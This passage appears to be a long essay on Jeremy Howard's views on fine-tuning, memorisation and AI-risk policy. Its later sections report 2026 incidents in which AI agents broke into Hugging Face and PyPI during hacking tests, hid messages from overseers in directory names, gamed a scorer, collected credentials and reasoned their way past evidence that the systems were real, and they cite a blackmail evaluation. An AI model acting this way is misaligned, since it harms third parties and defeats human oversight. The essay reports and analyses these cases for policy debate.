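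Howard told Latent Space that retrieval was an "inefficient hack". If someone asks a collection of papers for all the ways to make models run faster, the search will tend to return a paragraph that lists such methods, and may miss the papers that each describe one. He expected models to absorb the information better through fine-tuning, with retrieval added on top. In late 2023, Oded Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft compared the two as ways to give models facts, and found that retrieval consistently did better. Models struggled to learn new facts from further training unless the training data worded each one in many ways.

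### An hour of training and one test

Fine-tuning looks more promising for teaching a skill. Howard trains a Llama 2 model to turn English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Each training example has a description of a table, a question about it and the correct query. He uses ready-made software called Axolotl and changes little except the dataset. Training takes about an hour on his own graphics card, though he later told Latent Space it took 15 minutes.

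One reason fine-tuning costs so little is a technique called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, LoRA can train two smaller matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In the one test Howard shows, he asks for the number of competition hosts by theme, and the model writes a query that correctly counts the hosts and groups them by theme. He says he doesn't know whether the model would work in practice. To find out, he would need to ask it many questions about tables that were not in the training data and run its queries to see whether they return the right rows.

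He is similarly wary of leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. He says the scores are a poor guide to real use and that test questions sometimes leak into training data, as Nezhurina and colleagues suspected had happened with their riddle. He uses leaderboards to find candidates and then tries the models himself. Howard had just found evidence that a model might remember a question after seeing it only once, which would make leakage a more serious problem than if it took dozens of exposures.

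### Learning from a single example

In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe an odd result from training a model to answer multiple-choice science questions for a Kaggle competition. They trained it for three epochs, or passes through the full set of questions. The loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, normally falls gradually. Here it fell suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch, and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second. It barely moved within the second and third epochs.

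The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A loss of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 45%, 0.5 to about 61% and 0.2 to about 82%.

Howard had seen such steps before, and the cause had always been a bug. But these steps remained when he switched training software, and other people saw them in their own programs. They told him the model was simply memorising the questions. He found this hard to believe, because neural networks usually need to see an example many times to memorise it.

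He and Whitaker tested the idea by varying the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of examples moves the weights. They ran two epochs with the questions in the same order. In each epoch, the rate rose over the first tenth of the questions and then gradually fell. If the model memorised questions after one viewing, it should remember those seen at a high rate better than those seen at a low rate.

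The results matched. The loss didn't drop at once when the second epoch began, because the model had first seen those questions at a low learning rate. It fell sharply when training reached the questions from the high-rate period, then rose again towards the end, where the rate had been low.

Whitaker added a control in a companion report, *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, published by Weights & Biases. Training Llama 2 three times on the same 5,000 programming examples produced the sudden drops, but training it once on 15,000 different examples didn't, so the drops came from repetition. "Memorised" is a little strong for what happened after one viewing, because a rise from 45% to 61% is large for a single exposure but isn't perfect recall.

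Howard and Whitaker also tracked the loss on validation questions, which the model never trained on. In a three-epoch run, this loss got worse in the last epoch while the model's ranking of the answers kept improving, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, a model that gets six questions out of ten right, giving the right answer a probability of 60% on those six and 20% on the other four, has an average loss of 0.95. After more training, it gets seven right at 95% but gives the right answer only 1% on the other three. Its accuracy has risen from 60% to 70%, but its average loss has risen to 1.42. Howard therefore recommends tracking accuracy. That makes sense for a competition that scores only the ranking, but not when someone relies on the model's confidence.

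Their explanation is the idea behind ULMFiT, that a model already has the abilities after pre-training, so fine-tuning has to change very little. This fits well with a 2025 result in which Yiping Wang and colleagues raised a small model's score on a standard maths test from 36% to 73.6% by using reinforcement learning on a single maths problem, repeated many times. The model can't have learned that much mathematics from one problem, so the training must have brought out abilities it already had.

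Other research shows that fast learning can have unwanted effects. Also in 2025, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that showing a model a surprising text three times, at intervals, was enough to make the text's keywords turn up in answers to unrelated questions. What a model learns may also not last. In 2024, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into pre-training. Each exposure raised the probability the model gave them, but the effect faded as training moved on to other text.

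### Why Howard turned against his own recipe

Howard and Whitaker worried that a model which learns this fast might also forget fast. If it saw ten examples of a common pattern and then one exception, it might remember the exception and forget the pattern. The next month, Howard gave Latent Space a related reason for calling the three-stage recipe wrong. He had designed ULMFiT to end with a narrow classifier, which didn't need to stay good at anything else, but a chatbot does. His example was Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, mostly on code. It got better at programming and worse at other things.

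Howard's remedy was to keep every kind of data in the mix throughout training. He wanted to drop the idea of fine-tuning and speak only of "continued pre-training", which would move gradually towards better and more specialised data. He thought Code Llama might have kept its other abilities if about half of its training data had been something other than code. This was only a proposal, and he admitted that he still didn't know how to fine-tune language models properly.

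By March 2026 he was less worried. He told Scarfe that the loss of general ability is real but "not as bad as people think", and that developers can often avoid it by checking how each layer of the network responds during training. In his experience, models that learned two similar tasks usually got better at both.

Forgetting depends on the training method as well as the mix of data. In 2023 Howard also blamed forgetting for the harm he thought RLHF did to models. But in 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on example answers, even when both taught the new task equally well. The best predictor of forgetting was how far training shifted the model's answers on the new task. A developer may therefore be able to keep separate stages, provided each one changes the model no more than necessary.

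## From how models work to arguments about catastrophic risk

*A Hackers' Guide to Language Models* doesn't discuss catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society or humanity. Howard had written about it earlier in 2023, in two articles and an unfinished draft, and he returned to it in his 2026 interview with Scarfe. Some of his arguments rely on the same account of how models work as the lecture, while others would hold however models worked.

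Leading AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the first article, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. In July, Howard published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against plans to license the most powerful models. It grew out of his review of a draft of *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and perhaps licences for models that could endanger public safety. They thank Howard for his feedback, and one of them, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism.

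A sentence in Howard's unfinished draft, *What on earth is going on with AI?* (2023), is not necessarily his own opinion. He wrote the draft after talking to 54 experts, and it gives opposing answers under separate headings. One chapter consists of notes by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in favour of open models, and the next argues for central control.

### "They can only calculate numbers"

In the July essay, Howard argues that the law should govern how people use models, not how developers train them. A model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers. He reasons that training one harms nobody because it can't affect anything until someone connects it to a system that acts. Function calling illustrates the need for that connection, since GPT-4 could only output a request for Howard's program to run code. Howard doesn't use the example this way.

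In a footnote, he adds that developers should still think about ethics and impact. He claims only that they don't need to "ensure safety at the point of development". He would hold people liable for harm they do with a model. He would also require disclosure, and sometimes safety checks, before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Anderljung and colleagues think rules for particular sectors would miss some of the most severe risks. Regulators can supervise hospitals and power companies, but a general-purpose model may have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted, and criminals or hostile governments may exploit it. Howard objects that they assume this gap exists without studying it.

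Models caused harm before any release in 2026. That July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of those joined the attack.

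In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four break-ins during its pre-release tests. In the one that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a collection of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

These tests fit Howard's definition of use, which is making a model part of a system, because the companies had given the models tools, set them hacking tasks and reduced the usual safeguards. The tests therefore don't refute his premise, but his conclusion still fails because some of the trouble began in training. On May 12, during a training run, an OpenAI agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet through the same store. When Howard wrote the essay, training mostly meant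 comparing a model's output with text or with people's preferences, which gave the model no way to break into anything. Developers now also let models act on computers during training and reward the results, so development includes use.

Rules that took effect only at release would not have covered any of this, and liability would have applied only after the damage. The incidents also complicate Anderljung and colleagues' proposal that developers test for dangerous abilities before release, because these agents broke out during such tests. Any requirement to test must also require containment and ensure that someone will stop a test that goes wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to agents moving through its network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

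Lazar and colleagues had argued that any harm a rogue AI might do would come much sooner from a "rogue human" using AI. The draft gives the example of chess, where people working with programs beat the best programs alone for years after computers beat the world champion. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit this order neatly, because no person chose the target. But Lazar and colleagues also had negligent and reckless users in mind, and a company that runs hacking tests with poor containment might count as one. Anyone worried about either rogue AI or careless people would have wanted better containment.

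### One premise, two conclusions

Howard's second argument is that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make a misuse-proof pen or computer. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it for a new purpose, including one the developer tried to prevent. The only way to guarantee safety would be to keep the weights private and offer the public a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

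Anderljung and colleagues accept most of this. They list fine-tuning as one way a model can gain abilities after release, and they describe reliable control of powerful models as a largely unsolved problem. They conclude that developers should be cautious about publishing the weights of the most capable models, since a developer can't recall copies of the weights the way it can withdraw a service.

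Howard concludes that access should be broad, partly because he doesn't think restrictions can last. He argues that weights are just numbers that people can steal and copy, and that many companies could afford the roughly $100 million it then cost to train a leading model. Some examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* support him. People posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online within about a week of its release, in breach of Meta's terms. Researchers took about two years to make an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

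His other reason is that most people would use powerful models to create and protect. If an attacker's model can find a weak point in infrastructure, he argues, a defender's model can find it too. But the defender still has to fix it. Howard admits that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be "a big job", though a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers. If defenders secure 99% of 10,000 vulnerable machines, an attacker still has 100 to choose from. Equal access therefore helps defenders most where repairs are quick, as with software that updates itself, and least where someone has to replace equipment.

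This makes a delay valuable even if restrictions eventually fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's notes in the draft favour open models but suggest holding back each new leading one for about 90 days, so that people can use it to find and report security flaws. Anderljung and colleagues also compare a delay to security research, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. But instead of setting a time limit, they would wait until safe deployment is "demonstrably feasible". Howard thinks no open model could ever meet that condition, since anyone can retrain it.

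### Memory outside the model

The draft's case for urgency explains that the models of 2023 could not develop agency because they had no "state", meaning they kept nothing between sessions, as the lecture's kangaroo example shows. Howard expected this to change because people would want an assistant that remembered them and kept working while they were away. Such a model might develop goals of its own, including self-preservation.

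A model that forgets everything between calls can still pursue a project for days if it can write notes and read them back. By 2026, agents could work for long periods, though the models' own memory had not changed much. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI found that its agents' message boards often began when one agent saved a note as a memory aid and other agents discovered it. OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt the package store in early July, but by July 8 agents had found a way to encode new ones in directory names.

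The evidence about goals is more mixed. In the first danger the draft describes, a company tells an AI to maximise its return from making paperclips, and the AI starts turning the Earth's crust into paperclips. In the second, a model develops its own wish to survive and treats people as a threat.

The Hugging Face attack resembles the paperclip story on a small scale. Many of the agents had hacking tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. Most had already worked out the secret answer meant to prove their success, but they reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

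Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. OpenAI saw some agents set their own tasks aside to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them that goal, but it arose from their tasks and is still far from a wish to survive. The draft was right that lasting memory would make agents more dangerous, but so far the danger has come from agents using unapproved means to pursue the goals people gave them.

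### Testing claims of doom

The draft presents the case that claims of AI doom are not "measurable and testable", under a heading that calls the threat a "sensationalised distraction". On this view, people want power and fear death, so they assume that a machine built to sound human will too, even though it is an "advanced calculator". Frightening stories are also easy to remember, which makes them seem more likely. The passage concedes that a sensational story can still be true.

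This is only one side of the draft, but in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* Howard said something similar himself. He told Scarfe that the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early advocate of the view that advanced AI could destroy humanity, had clearly turned out to be wrong "at many levels", but didn't say which. When Scarfe said that Yudkowsky's side would dispute this, Howard compared them to a doomsday cult, which can always explain away criticism unless it names a date. The two criticisms conflict, because evidence can't have shown a claim to be wrong if no evidence can count against it.

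Researchers can't run an experiment on extinction, but they can test some of the steps in the argument, such as whether a model will do something harmful to complete a task. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The scenario was contrived and left the model few other options, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

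After the real incidents in 2026, Anthropic measured how readily its models would repeat them. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so they might behave differently in a real system.

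Such tests don't depend on whether a model wants anything. The draft rightly warns against treating machines as human, but the warning applies to reassuring explanations as well as frightening ones. Anthropic first reached a reassuring conclusion by treating Claude's words like a person's testimony. In July, it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as its written reasoning repeatedly claimed. Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. It usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

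A break-in is very far from a catastrophe, and Anthropic thinks its four break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But isolation can't fully solve the problem, because useful agents need access to outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's own checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, so a good result on the next set of checks would not be very reassuring.

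### "Even if" AI becomes extremely powerful

Howard's main argument against licensing applies whether or not AI becomes extremely powerful. In the July essay, he argues that if AI stops short of superhuman power, licensing is unnecessary and may protect a few companies from competition, though society could live with that. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he considers licensing dangerous because a few companies would have the full models while everyone else would have only a restricted service.

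People who wanted money or power would then do whatever they could to get the full models, such as stealing the weights, training their own or rising to the top of the organisations in control. Howard thinks the most power-hungry people would tend to win, and the rest of society would have nothing comparable to defend itself with. The result could be subjugation or violence. He calls this the "Dislightenment", a reversal of the Enlightenment's spread of education and the vote. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment*, endorsed his conclusions as "basic truths" but didn't examine the argument.

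In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard describes his argument against licensing as "an even if thing". He says he could also have argued that AI won't become so powerful, but chose not to because "We're all just guessing". His opposition therefore doesn't rest on his claim that models can't extrapolate. The present risk that worries him most is that people who rely on AI will stop becoming more competent, which is closely related to his criticism of coding agents.

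His advice not to rush depends more on timing. Lazar and colleagues thought that runaway AI would need a major scientific advance that nobody could yet anticipate. In the July essay, Howard wrote "We have time" and cited a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK. They put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at under 1%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that could do nearly all human work at least as cheaply as people. To get their figure, they multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including inventing the right algorithms and mass-producing cheap robots. This method easily produces small numbers, since ten steps that each have a 60% chance if the earlier ones succeed have a joint chance of 0.6%.

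In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* still recommended addressing more urgent harms first and mentioned some evidence that progress had slowed. Forecasts now put AGI much sooner. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly expected AGI within two to three years. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. Both have an interest in AI's success, and minimal AGI is an easier target than replacing nearly all human work. Even so, the forecast Howard cited is no longer a good reason to assume governments have until 2043.

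The concentration argument still holds under shorter forecasts, which if anything make it more urgent, but it has other problems. Howard says that weights are so easy to steal that controlling them is pointless, but also that control would give a few groups enormous power. He reconciles these claims by saying that criminals and governments would be among those who got the models, while law-abiding people would not. That danger is plausible, but it is different from rule by a single company.

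Publishing the weights also wouldn't make people equally powerful. The draft explains that data, money and AI's usefulness for improving AI already favour large companies, even without licensing. Running models also takes hardware. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, which nobody could do at home with a copy of the weights and one graphics card.

The argument also assumes that whoever has a model controls it. OpenAI had a security team and monitoring software, and its agents still operated outside their limits for more than a week. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Many more people would then have the same problem, with fewer resources to handle it. A possible reply, suggested by Narayanan and Kapoor's notes in the draft, is that society should expect some agents to misbehave and limit the damage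 any one of them can do, partly by having many different models. It is unclear how well that would work against hundreds of agents acting together.

Other facts about the attack support Howard's warning about information advantages. The public had no access to the model behind most of the attack, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to find out what had happened. METR's investigation involved six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted every important omission.

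Anderljung and colleagues would reduce it through reporting duties, whistleblower protections and outside scrutiny, and Howard also supports some disclosure rules. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every incident and have the most serious ones investigated further, ideally by independent researchers. A legal duty to do this could cover models before release without restricting who may train them.
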